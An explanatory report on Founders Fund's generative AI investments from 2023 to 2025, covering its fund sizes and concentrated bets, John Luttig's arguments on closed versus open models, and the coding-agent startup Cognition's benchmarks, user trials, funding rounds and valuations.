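# Founders Fund's generative AI investments, 2023–2025

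## The firm, its funds and the money available for AI

Founders Fund is a venture capital firm in San Francisco. Such firms raise money from investors and buy shares in private companies, hoping to sell them for much more when the companies go public or are bought. Peter Thiel, Ken Howery and Luke Nosek, who knew each other from the payments company PayPal, started Founders Fund in 2005 with a fund of $50 million, of which Thiel supplied $38 million. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, venture firms invested heavily in generative AI, software that produces text, code or images. From then until the end of 2025, Founders Fund bought shares in companies including OpenAI, Crusoe, which builds data centres, and Cognition, which makes a coding agent (an AI system that carries out software tasks in many steps, running and testing code itself).

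Founders Fund had 38 employees in 2025 and managed about $17 billion. Any one of its three directors, Thiel, Napoleon Ta and Trae Stephens, can veto a deal above $10 million. All the partners invest across sectors, according to Private Equity Wire's *Founders Fund closes USD1.3bn VC fund*, so the firm has had no separate team that must find AI investments every year.

The firm also tends to put a large share of a fund into a few companies. Cooley's *Founders Fund Closes $1.3 Billion Fund* (2016), an announcement by the firm's lawyers, quotes the partner Brian Singerman as saying the firm was "not afraid to go all in" when it raised its sixth fund that year. Singerman has since left the partnership. Bao's *If SpaceX Fails, This Fund No Longer Exists*, written for a Chinese financial news site, reports that he dismissed portfolio management, reserves and ownership targets as nonsense in a podcast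 interview in June 2026. He also said that the job was to put as much money as possible into the best companies at the best available price, and that more than 98% of the decision came down to the founder.

Founders Fund put $20 million into the rocket company SpaceX in 2008 and kept buying, and by May 2026 the stake could have been worth more than $60 billion, according to Axios' *Founders Fund partner talks SpaceX* (2026). Bao gives a total outlay of about $600 million for roughly 3% of the company, worth over $50 billion at the share price planned for its stock market listing. Most of that was still a paper gain on unsold shares. The Next Web pointed out that lock-up rules usually stop big holders from selling everything at a listing, and that an owner of 3% could not sell at once without moving the price.

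It is hard to judge the method from this one result. Singerman believed that Founders Fund would not exist if SpaceX had failed, which supports the case for the partners' judgement in 2008 but also shows how much luck a concentrated investor needs.

### Funds, rounds and cheques

News about venture capital mixes up three different sums of money, and the AI deals are impossible to follow without separating them.

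A hypothetical venture firm has a $100 million fund. Most of the money comes from limited partners, the outside institutions and individuals who invest in the fund. They promise this money, known as committed capital, and the firm calls for it as it finds companies to invest in. A startup then decides to sell $40 million of new shares, which is called a funding round. The investors agree that the startup is worth $160 million before the new money arrives (the pre-money valuation) and therefore $200 million afterwards (the post-money valuation). The venture firm negotiates those terms, which makes it the lead investor, and buys $25 million of the shares. Four other investors buy the remaining $15 million.

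The firm invested $25 million, a quarter of its $100 million fund, in the startup's $40 million round. It now owns an eighth of the startup, which is valued at $200 million. The press release will probably include the size of the round and the valuation, but not the amount the firm invested.

A headline such as "Founders Fund leads $400 million round" means that the firm set the terms. The lead investor usually puts in the most money, but not always, and Founders Fund's share of such a round could be $100 million or $350 million. A firm's investment can also be much smaller than the round when another investor leads. Hornstein, in *Founders Fund Takes a Bigger Bite of Anduril*, found from financial documents that Founders Fund put about $624 million into a roughly $4 billion round for the defence company Anduril, which two other firms led. Reporters seldom see such documents, and for many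 deals the amount a firm invested never becomes public.

A firm like Founders Fund also keeps separate funds for companies at different stages. An early-stage fund buys into young companies, where a few million dollars can secure a meaningful share, while a growth fund buys into large, mature private companies, where that takes hundreds of millions. Founders Fund numbers the two series separately, so its eighth early-stage fund and second growth fund both date from 2022.

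### Three kinds of AI company

The companies fall into three groups. Model companies, such as OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, train foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models on which other products run. Application companies, such as Cognition, which makes a coding agent, sell products built on these models. Infrastructure companies, such as Crusoe, supply the computing, power, data or tools that the other two groups need.

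Any total for Founders Fund's AI spending depends on which companies are counted, and some are hard to classify. The Information, reporting on the firm's 2025 annual meeting for investors, listed OpenAI, Crusoe and General Matter among the firm's biggest AI bets. General Matter is a nuclear fuel startup that Founders Fund incubated. It is connected to AI because data centres need electricity and reactors need fuel, but it would have customers even if language models did not exist. Counting it as AI infrastructure is defensible, though it makes the AI total larger.

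### The fund that Thiel cut in half

In March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT appeared, Founders Fund cut its eighth early-stage fund from around $1.8 billion to around $900 million, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023). Thiel proposed the cut, and not everyone at the firm supported it at first.

The reason had to do with prices. The firm had raised the fund just before technology shares and startup valuations fell, and it thought the slump might last for years. It reasoned that if there were fewer deals and each cost less, a venture fund should shrink in proportion, because a firm with too much money would end up overpaying or buying things it did not want. The reasoning that Axios reported did not involve AI. The slowdown did constrain the firm at the time. *Founders Fund* (Ziebelman and Montgomery, 2024), a teaching case for Stanford's business school, describes how the firm had to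 change the rate at which it invested in 2022 and 2023.

The firm moved the other half into a ninth fund instead of returning it to the limited partners. The ninth fund would start only when the eighth had committed all its money, and the firm would charge management fees on that half only from then on. These fees are customarily about 2% a year. At that rate, which may differ from the firm's own, Founders Fund gave up about $18 million a year by waiting. That would hurt a large firm with many junior staff, but Axios noted that Founders Fund could bear it more easily because it employed only about 30 people.

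Several well-known firms had cut their funds by a quarter to a half after the dotcom crash. Accel tried the same split into two funds in 2002, but its limited partners resisted and it settled for a 32% cut instead.

The ninth fund reportedly launched in October 2025. If the firm kept to its 2023 terms, it had by then committed all $900 million of its eighth fund, which had been due to start investing in the second quarter of 2023. Over about thirty months, that would average roughly $360 million a year for young companies of every kind.

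Critics of the cut argued at the time that a slump would keep companies private for longer, so they would need more venture money. Founders Fund replied that its second growth fund could cover such needs, and it kept that fund at $3.4 billion despite talk of cutting it too. The critics look right on this point in hindsight. AI companies stayed private and sought sums that no early-stage fund could have supplied, and Founders Fund raised more than $10 billion of new growth money within a little over three years of the cut. The firm was also partly right, because growth funds did end up meeting these needs, but they had to be far bigger than the one it had in 2023.

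### Two growth funds in about a year

The third growth fund closed at $4.6 billion in April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Thiel-Backed Venture Capital Firm Closes $4.6B Founders Fund III* (2025) took the figure from a filing with the US securities regulator, in which Founders Fund reported 270 investors. The total was well above the $3 billion the press had reported earlier, and a significant part came from the firm's own general partners. The fund's lawyers, Cooley, confirmed the size that August in *Founders Fund Closes $4.6 Billion Growth III Fund* (2025).

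A year later the firm had used up that money, and early in 2026 it set out to raise more. The Information reported that this was the first time in the firm's two decades that it had asked limited partners for more cash within two years of its previous fundraising. The firm raised $6 billion for its fourth growth fund, its largest ever, which became public knowledge on May 1, 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Thiel’s Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026), $4.5 billion came from limited partners, including sovereign wealth funds, and $1.5 billion from the firm's senior management and employees, including Thiel.

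Insiders put up a quarter of the fund, which is a large share. The people choosing the companies therefore lose their own money if they choose badly, which should reassure limited partners somewhat. But the insiders' stake is weaker evidence of caution than it might seem, because people who have just made a fortune on paper from one enormous investment may be unusually willing to make another.

### Fewer companies, larger cheques

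Founders Fund has been making larger growth investments in fewer companies, according to figures that partners gave investors at the annual meeting in September 2025. The first growth fund put an average of about $55 million into each of 31 companies, the second put $225 million into each of 15, and the third planned to put $460 million into each of 10. The last row below shows what the third fund actually bought, according to a later account in The Information from a person familiar with the firm's fundraising.

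| Growth fund | Companies | Average per company | Product | Size of fund | Average as share of fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2020) | 31 | $55 million | $1.7 billion | part of a $3 billion raise | about 3% of the product |
| Second (2022) | 15 | $225 million | $3.4 billion | $3.4 billion | about 7% |
| Third, as planned in September 2025 | 10 | $460 million | $4.6 billion | $4.6 billion | 10% |
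| Third, as reported in 2026 | 7 | $600 million | $4.2 billion | $4.6 billion | 13% |

The firm announced its first growth fund together with its seventh early-stage fund, at $3 billion for the pair, so the first product cannot be checked against a fund of known size, though it is well below that total. The next two products match their funds almost to the dollar, which is a little suspicious because a fund normally pays its fees and expenses out of committed capital and should have less than its headline size to invest. The most likely explanation is that somebody divided the size of each fund by the number of companies. In that case, $460 million reflects how many companies the firm wanted to own, and the average cheque would be somewhat smaller.

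The average investment per company grew more than eightfold between the first fund and the plan for the third. Fund size grew about 2.7 times while the number of companies fell by two-thirds, so investing in fewer companies contributed at least as much to the increase as raising more money.

Within months of the meeting, the firm had invested an average of about $600 million in each of seven companies. That was three fewer companies than it had told investors to expect, with cheques 30% larger. The investments total about $4.2 billion, which leaves about $400 million of the fund. Fees, reserves for later rounds and rounding in the average could each explain part of the difference, and $400 million would not have covered an eighth investment of the same size. This is presumably why The Information could describe the fund as already spent.

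One large cheque can distort an average of seven. If one were for $1.5 billion, the other six would average $450 million, almost exactly what the firm had planned for a typical company.

### How much of this was for AI

The money available for AI was less than the fund sizes suggest. The seven companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Cognition, but also Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software. Three AI companies at the average cheque would come to $1.8 billion, or about two fifths of the fund. This estimate is very rough, because the three cheques may not have been average and some of the remaining companies may also be AI companies.

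The other funds are harder to divide. The eighth early-stage fund and the second and third growth funds total $8.9 billion, which is close to the most the firm could have invested across all sectors between spring 2023 and the opening of the ninth fund. Older funds may have held some reserves, and venture firms sometimes raise one-off vehicles for a single deal. The $8.9 billion also had to cover investments in defence, space and finance. When the firm cut the size of the early-stage fund in 2023, Axios was already asking how much of the second growth fund would go into a large round for Stripe, a payments company. Hornstein estimates that Founders Fund will have invested a total of at least $2.6 billion in Anduril once that company's latest round closes, which is more than half the size of the third growth fund.

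The Information said the $6 billion that Founders Fund raised in 2026 was for backing mature startups and gave Anduril as an example, so this was not an AI fund either.

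## How the firm's investors argued about AI

Founders Fund's investors wrote and spoke about AI for themselves, and the firm never published a shared thesis. The fullest account was John Luttig's essay *Hallucinations in AI*, which ran in July 2023 in Pirate Wires, a publication started by Mike Solana, the firm's chief marketing officer.

Luttig thought most public claims about AI came from people who needed them to be true. Very few people had built the leading models (OpenAI and Anthropic together employed fewer than 800), and much of the rest of the technology industry feared missing out. He asked readers to be suspicious of his essay too, because Founders Fund had invested in Scale, which prepares training data for AI developers, and in an unnamed "large foundation model provider".

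### A few winning models, mostly closed

Luttig suspected that a few model companies would take most of the value, as had happened in almost every technology market. Hundreds of operating systems exist, for example, but only a handful ever mattered. He therefore doubted the new companies raising $50 million or more in their first rounds to build a cheaper or less restricted alternative to OpenAI's models. Their plans made most sense if GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was close to the limit of the technology, since others could then catch up, but Luttig expected much better models within five years. Even if the next one disappointed, he argued, people had barely begun to put GPT-4 to use.

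Luttig also expected closed models to beat open ones for most products. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and customers pay for access. Luttig compared open models with Android and closed models with the iPhone, which had 21% of smartphone shipments but 50% of revenue and 82% of profits. By those figures, Apple earned almost four times as much revenue per phone as its rivals, and about 17 times as much profit.

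The comparison is weaker than it looks because Google gives Android away and earns its money from advertising and app sales, which phone profits don't include. Luttig's other example, Linux, is an open operating system that beat its open rivals, so a market can settle on a single system that nobody owns. Even if only a few AI models win, they could be open.

In 2023 he preferred closed models mostly for their quality. He thought their developers maintained them better, and he expected customers to become more demanding. He made exceptions for large companies that wanted to keep data on their own machines, and for uses such as live speech, where speed matters more than quality.

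In 2024 Luttig took a harder line in a second essay, *The future of foundation models is closed-source*. The technology investing newsletter Investing 101 quotes its main claims in an issue titled *The Tail That Wags The Dog*. Luttig wrote that open models weren't really free, because users still had to pay for chips and electricity, often more than a closed model's developer would charge them. He argued that because AI developers had all trained on the same internet text, the advantage would pass to companies with private data, including data from their own users. He also argued that publishing American models would arm China.

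The evidence from 2026 supports the claim about quality fairly well. Tunguz's *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier* reports that open-weight models have kept catching up with closed ones but have never clearly led on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. Closed models were far ahead in 2023. The R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up in 2025, and the two sides stayed level for nearly a year until a new generation of closed models pulled ahead in 2026.

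Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* argues that models are becoming a commodity, and cites a Stanford report in which the gap on this site fell from 8% to 1.7% in a year. The site's ratings work like those in chess. At ratings of around 1,300, an 8% gap means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 65 times in 100, and a 1.7% gap means about 53 times in 100. The smaller gap is close to a coin toss, but the ratings only measure which answers people like in a chat. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that the frontier is moving to subjects that are not on the public web, where open developers will struggle to follow. Luttig made a similar point about private data in 2024.

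Luttig was less accurate about which models application companies would use. Tunguz reports that Coinbase, Lindy, Harvey and Cursor have been switching some of their work to open models, because these are now good enough and the best closed ones keep getting more expensive. Luttig had named Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, as one of several promising startups in 2023.

Open models can be widely used without earning much revenue, though. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, cost about 88% less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for the same amount of text, according to Dubach. If customers divided their text evenly between the two, Anthropic would still get about 89% of the money. So open models could become very common in applications while closed ones kept most of the revenue, as in the iPhone comparison. Cheap rivals could eventually force down the prices of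 closed models, but that had not yet happened to the most advanced ones.

The cost of training open models also favours Luttig's argument. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that programmers can give their time to an open software project, but training a model takes expensive hardware and energy. Artzi adds that if some open developers train on the outputs of closed models, as their rivals allege, they are largely relying on what the closed companies spent. That would support Luttig's view that open development does not pay for itself, but it would also mean that closed companies cannot keep all the value they create.

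Later events have weakened the national security argument most. Luttig worried about American open models reaching China, but by July 2026 Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek were all releasing or previewing large models, and Moonshot's newest was open-weight. Keeping American models closed would not take those models away from anyone. That month Microsoft organised a letter, signed by 235 companies, in defence of open-weight models (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories argued that closed models can also be breached or misused, and can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) likewise objected that closed models leak. That objection shows only that closed models are not perfectly safe, since a model that might leak is still harder to get than one anybody can download.

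### Tools, applications and too much venture money

Luttig was also sceptical of companies that sold tools for models. Suppose a model can read only twenty pages at a time, and a startup sells software that cuts long documents into pieces for it. If the next model can read a thousand pages, most customers no longer need the software. Luttig thought much of what venture firms called the "AI stack" had this problem, because it made up for weaknesses that model companies were working to remove. He added that a large market for tools mattered less if a handful of models dominated.

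Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture firms, has done very well in the area that Luttig doubted. The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza* reports that in a single month SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Together the deals were worth over $8 billion to Andreessen Horowitz. Founders Fund had missed both startups, although it had invested in both buyers.

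Most of the $8 billion probably came from Cursor. The Information reported that SpaceX's price for Cursor could reach $60 billion, and at that price a stake of about 13% would account for the whole sum. But Cursor is an application company, so its sale is weak evidence about tools. OpenRouter's sale is more informative, even if it brought in less. Customers use OpenRouter to reach many different models, and it would have little purpose if they all settled on one, so its sale is evidence against Luttig's doubts about a market with many models. It does not show that he was wrong about tools that patch a model's weaknesses, because OpenRouter does not do that.

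Cursor raises a problem for Luttig's view of applications. He noticed that established software companies could quickly add a language model to their products, whereas few had managed the earlier move to cloud computing. He concluded that startups would win only with new kinds of product that established companies could not copy without rebuilding their own. He cited GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, as an example of an established company winning. Cursor entered the same market with a fairly familiar code editor with AI built in, and its annualized revenue has passed $2.7 billion.

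Luttig could reply that Cursor became a new kind of product as its AI took over more of the work. That may be true, but by that reasoning almost any successful startup would fit his rule after the fact. Founders Fund's own test of the rule was Cognition, whose agent was meant to do software tasks itself rather than help a programmer write code.

Andreessen Horowitz bought into many AI companies, and a fair comparison of the two firms' methods would include the ones that failed, not just these deals. Still, $8 billion would cover the losses on a very large number of failed early-stage investments, since a firm may put only a few million dollars into each.

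Luttig's last argument was that venture investors had a strong reason to believe in openings for young companies, whether or not these existed. Venture firms owned little of Nvidia or Microsoft, had supplied only a small part of OpenAI's capital, and had put no money into the image generator Midjourney. Without such openings, they would miss the most important technology in decades. He worried that they would spend money faster than winners appeared.

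A Founders Fund colleague who heard dozens of pitches a month blamed fashion more than money. Writing in Pirate Wires (2024) that May, the investor complained that someone now said "artificial intelligence" within the first five minutes of every meeting, whatever the product. The investor argued that the average venture capitalist looks for the best company in a socially approved "space", which had been e-commerce, then the sharing economy, then gaming and crypto, and was now AI. The complaint was about how investors choose companies, and the investor still expected some AI companies to change daily life at least as much as smartphones had.

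### Calls to slow AI down

Luttig said in 2023 that he took seriously the risk of an AI takeoff, in which AI improves itself so fast that people lose control of it. He wrote that nobody knew how adversarial AI would become in five to ten years. But he rejected calls to slow down. He thought many signatories of that year's "Pause Giant AI Experiments" letter were developers who had fallen behind and wanted time to catch up. He also thought that China's government would welcome an American pause for the same reason, and that workers such as copywriters had jobs to protect.

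He also thought that a prophecy of apocalypse was unfalsifiable, because it could always come true later. He saw no evidence of feedback loops tight enough to produce a takeoff, and he feared that early alarm would make people ignore real dangers.

These objections do not fit together well. If tight feedback loops would be evidence of a coming takeoff, people can look for them, so the prediction is at least partly testable. Waiting for such evidence is also risky if it appears only shortly before the danger. Self-interest gives a developer that is behind a reason to want a pause, but it also gives a firm that owns part of a leading developer a reason to oppose one.

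### Do investors believe what they own?

All of Luttig's arguments are open to the suspicion that they defend investments his firm had already made. Investing 101 argues that investors should form a view of the world before they invest, but often invest first and defend the purchase afterwards. The second essay on closed models ended with a reminder that Founders Fund owned part of OpenAI. Vinod Khosla, another prominent opponent of open models at the frontier, had also invested in OpenAI. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz publicly attacked Luttig's essay, and his firm had invested in several companies that benefit from open models, including Databricks and Mistral. Josh Wolfe, another venture investor, joked that people's positions depended on which companies they owned.

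Investing 101 accepts that most investors sincerely hold their views when they buy, but argues that the problem comes later, when the facts change and they have money at stake. This is hard to test in Luttig's case because Founders Fund already owned part of a model company when he published his first essay, so outsiders can't tell whether his belief or the investment came first.

Some of the evidence suggests that investors' opinions about AI did not simply follow their holdings. Luttig warned that venture firms were inventing opportunities, which was an awkward claim for a venture firm to publish. Andreessen Horowitz defended open models even though it owned some OpenAI shares, and OpenAI itself later signed the 2026 letter supporting them. Founders Fund also later invested in Databricks and in Prime Intellect, which helps people pool their computers to train models that they own together,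 so its holdings gave it reasons both to support and to oppose open models.

Solana responded to the quarrel by saying that "almost nobody knows what they think, or why." Conflicts of interest are a good reason to check an investor's claims, but they don't show which claims are false. Luttig's forecast about closed models most needed checking because his firm stood to gain from it, but it has held up better than his doubts about a market with many models.

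### From caution to very large cheques

Thiel sounded much less cautious than Luttig when Founders Fund led a $600 million round for Crusoe in December 2024. "The biggest risk with AI is that we don't go big enough," he said in Crusoe's (2024) announcement. Lead investors are usually enthusiastic in such announcements, so this is weak evidence of what he believed. The Information reported that he told the firm's limited partners the following September that scale would decide who won the AI race. It described the firm as having moved from caution to concentrated bets. Rivals, by contrast, often backed several companies in the same market.

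In 2025 Thiel also gave the New York Times a cooler opinion of AI, calling it "more than a nothing burger" but "less than the total transformation of our society" and comparing it to the internet in the late 1990s. Fortune (2026) quotes the interview in an article about his sale of Nvidia shares, after which he bought shares in Apple and Microsoft.

Most of these statements can be reconciled. The internet boom of the late 1990s produced a few enormous companies and many worthless ones, and an investor who expects the same from AI should want large stakes in very few companies. Selling Nvidia also fits this view if Thiel thought the shares had become too expensive. The idea that the main danger was a lack of ambition does not fit, because investors in the late 1990s were very ambitious and still lost fortunes.

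The firm seems mostly to have kept the same beliefs and applied them with more money. If a few companies will take most of the value, a firm should avoid small AI startups and buy stakes in the likely winners, as Luttig's 2023 essay already suggested. He remarked that venture firms owned little of the leading companies, but this was a problem mainly for early-stage funds, since a firm with billions of dollars in growth funds could buy in later at a higher price. Success elsewhere may also have helped. By autumn 2025 Founders Fund had a paper gain of more than $19.5 billion on SpaceX, The Information reported, which was more than all the money it managed.

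But Thiel's argument about scale added something to Luttig's. Luttig had stressed how few people it took to build a leading model, and later how much private data would matter. Neither point implies that the company with the most computing power wins, and that claim is the best justification for paying for data centres. The firm also needed more confidence than Luttig had shown when he ended his first essay by warning that nothing was certain so early. Luttig was not one of the three directors who could veto a large deal, so his essays are only indirect evidence of why the firm made one.

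The firm did not differ from its rivals for long. Within months of the meeting where it presented its concentrated approach, it owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete for the same customers. Owning both is still consistent with believing that only a few companies will win, but it suggests that the firm was less sure which ones.

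## Cognition and its coding agent Devin

Scott Wu and his co-founders started Cognition in November 2023. The company became Founders Fund's test of Luttig's rule for application startups. Coding assistants at the time mostly suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. Cognition wanted programmers to hand over a whole task and come back when it was finished.

### One task, step by step

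A user gives Devin a job in a chat message. Devin works on its own computer in the cloud, with a command line, a code editor and a web browser. A language model picks an action, such as opening a file or running a test, then uses the result to pick the next one.

Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) includes a short example from scikit-learn, a free machine learning library. Someone had reported a bug and suggested a one-line fix.

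1. Devin inserted the suggested line exactly where the bug report said to put it.
2. It added the test code from the bug report to the project's test file.
3. It ran the tests and got errors, because the new line used a variable that did not exist yet at that point in the program.
4. It corrected the line, ran the tests again, got a pass and stopped.

A chatbot could easily have stopped after the first step and returned a broken fix. In ordinary use, Devin finishes by opening a pull request, a proposed change that a programmer reviews before adding it to the main code.

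### The launch and its benchmark

Wu (2024) wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that Devin could carry out engineering tasks requiring thousands of decisions, learn over time and fix its own mistakes. He also wrote that it had completed real jobs from Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers. Most people could not check these claims because they had to join a waiting list to use Devin.

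The launch included one measurable result, Devin's score on SWE-bench. SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from popular open-source projects, each with tests that fail before the correct change and pass after it. Cognition drew 570 at random and, for each one, gave Devin the project's code, the text of the request and 45 minutes. Devin solved 79, or 13.86%. The best earlier system had solved 1.96%, or 4.80% when researchers told it which files to edit.

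With 570 tasks, the random choice of tasks could move the score by about three percentage points either way, which is too little to explain a gap that large. But the earlier systems were language models that could not test their fixes, and Cognition acknowledged that the comparison was not strictly like for like. It also found that 72% of Devin's successes took more than ten minutes, which suggests that repeated attempts helped a lot. For an investor, this was good evidence that coding agents would work, but weaker evidence that Cognition had an advantage its rivals could not copy, since they could also let a model run tests.

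A widely watched video on the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs argued that Cognition's Upwork demonstration overstated what Devin had done, as SiliconANGLE recalled in 2026, and many programmers became suspicious of the company's other claims.

### What outsiders found

Devin went on general sale in December 2024. An engineer at Liquid AI tried it on ten tasks in the company's chat application. According to *Testing Devin* (2024), Devin fully succeeded at one, the simplest, and partly at another. The ten attempts cost $212.

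*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) describes a longer trial at the research company Answer.AI. The team gave Devin 20 tasks, including building small applications, doing research and changing existing code. Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive. One success, a script that copied data from the note-taking service Notion into Google Sheets, took about an hour but only a few minutes of a person's attention.

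The testers chose and graded their own tasks, and 30 tasks between two companies is a small sample. The Answer.AI trial is damaging because the team could not predict which tasks would work. A programmer can personally do the tasks that Devin predictably fails, but if failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check everything, which can take longer than doing the work. One team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature before giving up and writing it in about 90 minutes. In another case, Devin spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service did not support.

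The Liquid AI engineer had become much more positive by April 2025. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares using Devin to giving each engineer three to five interns and calls the $500 monthly price a good investment. The engineer still found that Devin failed when a task became slightly more complex, and thought that one person could supervise only about five pieces of its work at a time.

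### Devin in late 2026

In *More Devins in More Places*, published in May 2026, Cognition reported that Devin committed 89% of the code from the company's engineers and that other AI agents committed the rest. Mercedes-Benz used Devin to finish in eight days a modernisation project that would have taken eight months. According to Cognition (2026), Citi had rolled Devin out to 14,000 engineers by December 2025, and customers were accepting nearly twice as many of its pull requests each day as in September.

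Devin's uses have also expanded. Customers can set it to start work when an alert arrives, and a newer product, Devin Bots, maintains a whole area of a company's software. About a fifth of Devin sessions now involve security.

Cognition picked these examples itself, and outside evidence is thinner. The tracking site Amplifying ranks Devin sixth of 47 coding agents, but found only two Devin pull requests in a sample of 1,805 recent public ones. The sample excludes private company code, where banks and carmakers would use Devin, but it suggests that programmers working on public code mostly choose something else.

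### Seven rounds in under three years

| Announced | Amount | Valuation | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $21 million | $350 million | Founders Fund |
| April 2024 | $175 million | $2 billion | Founders Fund |
| Early 2025 | undisclosed | nearly $4 billion | 8VC |
| September 2025 | over $400 million | $10.2 billion | Founders Fund |
| May 2026 | over $1 billion | $26 billion | Lux Capital, General Catalyst, 8VC |
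| September 2026 | over $2 billion | $48 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Accel, Founders Fund, General Catalyst, Avenir |
| December 2026 | over $3 billion | $78 billion | Founders Fund, General Catalyst, Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures, Avenir |

Founders Fund led or co-led five of the seven Cognition rounds and also bought shares in May 2026. Rojas (2026) calculates in *Cognition raises over $3 billion, triples valuation to $78 billion* that Cognition raised more than $6 billion in 2026.

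Cognition's second round, for $175 million, took place in April 2024, though databases date it inconsistently. NeuronFeed, for example, lists it under both April and September. The Wall Street Journal's *A Peter Thiel-Backed AI Startup, Cognition Labs, Seeks $2 Billion Valuation* (2024) described the talks on March 30, and *Cognition Labs Claims $2B Valuation After 6 Months and $175M Investment* (2024) reported the finished deal on April 25.

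Cognition's valuation rose almost sixfold between the first two rounds, when the company had no meaningful revenue. Fortune (2024) treated the talks as a possible sign of an AI bubble and noted that Cognition had already turned down offers at $1 billion. Founders Fund therefore invested at twice the valuation others had recently offered, before Devin was on general sale.

Founders Fund lists Cognition among the investments Luttig has worked on but does not say who led the deal. Neither he nor the firm appears to have publicly explained the investment at the time. Devin fits his rule about new kinds of product, since an established company could not get the same thing by adding a chat window to its code editor. The firm also puts great weight on founders, and because Cognition had no revenue, there was little else to judge. Its founding team had ten gold medals from the International Olympiad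 in Informatics, a programming contest for school students.

### Price against revenue

Investors often compare a young company's valuation with its annual recurring revenue (ARR), its current subscription income expressed as a yearly rate. Devin's ARR grew from $1 million in September 2024 to $73 million in June 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding startup Cognition raises $400M+ at $10.2B valuation* (2025). Cognition's $2 billion valuation in April 2024 was about 2,000 times Devin's ARR five months later, and its $10.2 billion valuation in September 2025 was about 140 times Devin's ARR that June.

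The second ratio is too high because Cognition had bought Windsurf, which made a code editor with AI built in, between the two dates. SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025) reports that OpenAI had reportedly offered $3 billion for Windsurf, but Google paid $2.3 billion to license its technology and hired its founders. Cognition bought what remained in July 2025 for an undisclosed price, including the product, most of the 250 employees and $82 million of ARR.

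Cognition said the purchase had more than doubled its ARR, VentureBeat reported, and the two figures imply the same. They total $155 million, so the $10.2 billion valuation was about 66 times the combined ARR. That multiple is still very high, but it is less than half the one in the first calculation. But Cognition had bought more than half of the combined ARR, which makes the total a weaker measure of demand for Devin.

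Three weeks after announcing the purchase, Cognition laid off 30 people. It offered nine months' pay to any of the roughly 200 remaining employees who chose to leave. Those who stayed would be expected to work six days and at least 80 hours a week.

From September 2025 to December 2026, Cognition's revenue grew roughly ninefold and its valuation 7.6-fold. Dina (2026) found in *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple* that investors paid about 53 times revenue in both May and September 2026, as annualized revenue rose from $492 million to almost $900 million. In December, annualized revenue was over $1.4 billion, which makes the $78 billion valuation at most 56 times revenue. Growing investor enthusiasm therefore does not explain the higher valuation, although investors had to stay very enthusiastic to keep paying more than 50 times revenue.

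The figures for 2026 are "run-rate" revenue rather than ARR. Companies usually calculate a run rate by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, but Entrepreneur India's *AI Coding Startup Cognition Raises USD 2Bn at USD 48Bn Valuation* (2026) notes that Cognition did not disclose its method. Cognition has charged for Devin partly by usage, so a run rate based on one busy month could overstate the year's revenue.

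Revenue also doesn't show whether Cognition makes money. The research firm Sacra judged that Windsurf charged its users less than it cost to run the product, mainly because of what it paid for AI models. Such a company loses more as it sells more, unless it raises prices or cuts costs. Cognition said in September 2025 that its net burn, the cash it had spent beyond what came in, was under $20 million. The Information later published a report titled *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn*.

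### What the first stake could be worth

Founders Fund has not disclosed how much of Cognition it owns. If it supplied all $21 million of the first round, and the $350 million valuation included the new money, it got 6% of the company, the most it could have bought in that round. Six percent is worth $2.9 billion at the September 2026 valuation and $4.7 billion at December's.

Those figures are too high because of dilution. Suppose an investor owns 6 of a company's 100 shares, and the company sells 10 new shares to somebody else. The investor now owns 6 of 110 shares, or about 5.5%. This does not necessarily make the investor poorer, since the company received money for the new shares.

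Cognition has repeatedly sold new shares, which reduces earlier investors' percentage stakes. The Information described the April 2024 valuation as $2 billion including the new money, so if Cognition raised exactly $175 million, it sold 8.75% of the company. It sold about 4% in the September 2025 round and in each of the three rounds of 2026. After those five rounds, the original 6% would be about 4.7%, worth roughly $3.6 billion at the December price, or more than 170 times the money invested. The early 2025 round and any shares issued to employees or used to pay for Windsurf would reduce the stake further.

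Founders Fund's total stake could be much larger, because it kept buying shares. If it had also supplied all $175 million of the second round, it would have owned about 14% of Cognition in April 2024. But it may have supplied much less, and its share of the later rounds is also unknown.

Founders Fund's third growth fund reportedly invested an average of $600 million in each of seven companies, including Cognition. Its investment in Cognition was probably below that average, because Cognition's September 2025 round raised only a little over $400 million from all investors.

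Any gain is also unrealized. The December investors bought only about 4% of the company, and the $78 billion valuation is accurate only if the other 96% is worth the same per share.

### Suppliers that are also rivals

Cognition did not train the models that first powered Devin. Its *A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* compared versions of Devin running on two OpenAI models. With the newer model, Devin was more likely to find the root cause of a problem instead of treating its symptoms. In this case a better model improved the product built around it, although Luttig had warned that better models would absorb such products.

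OpenAI and Anthropic now sell their own coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, and have a cost advantage over independent companies that pay to use their models. For example, if a task uses computing that costs a model company $6, and it charges outside customers $10 for the same use of its model, it can sell its own agent's work for $9 and make $3. An independent company that matched that price would lose $1.

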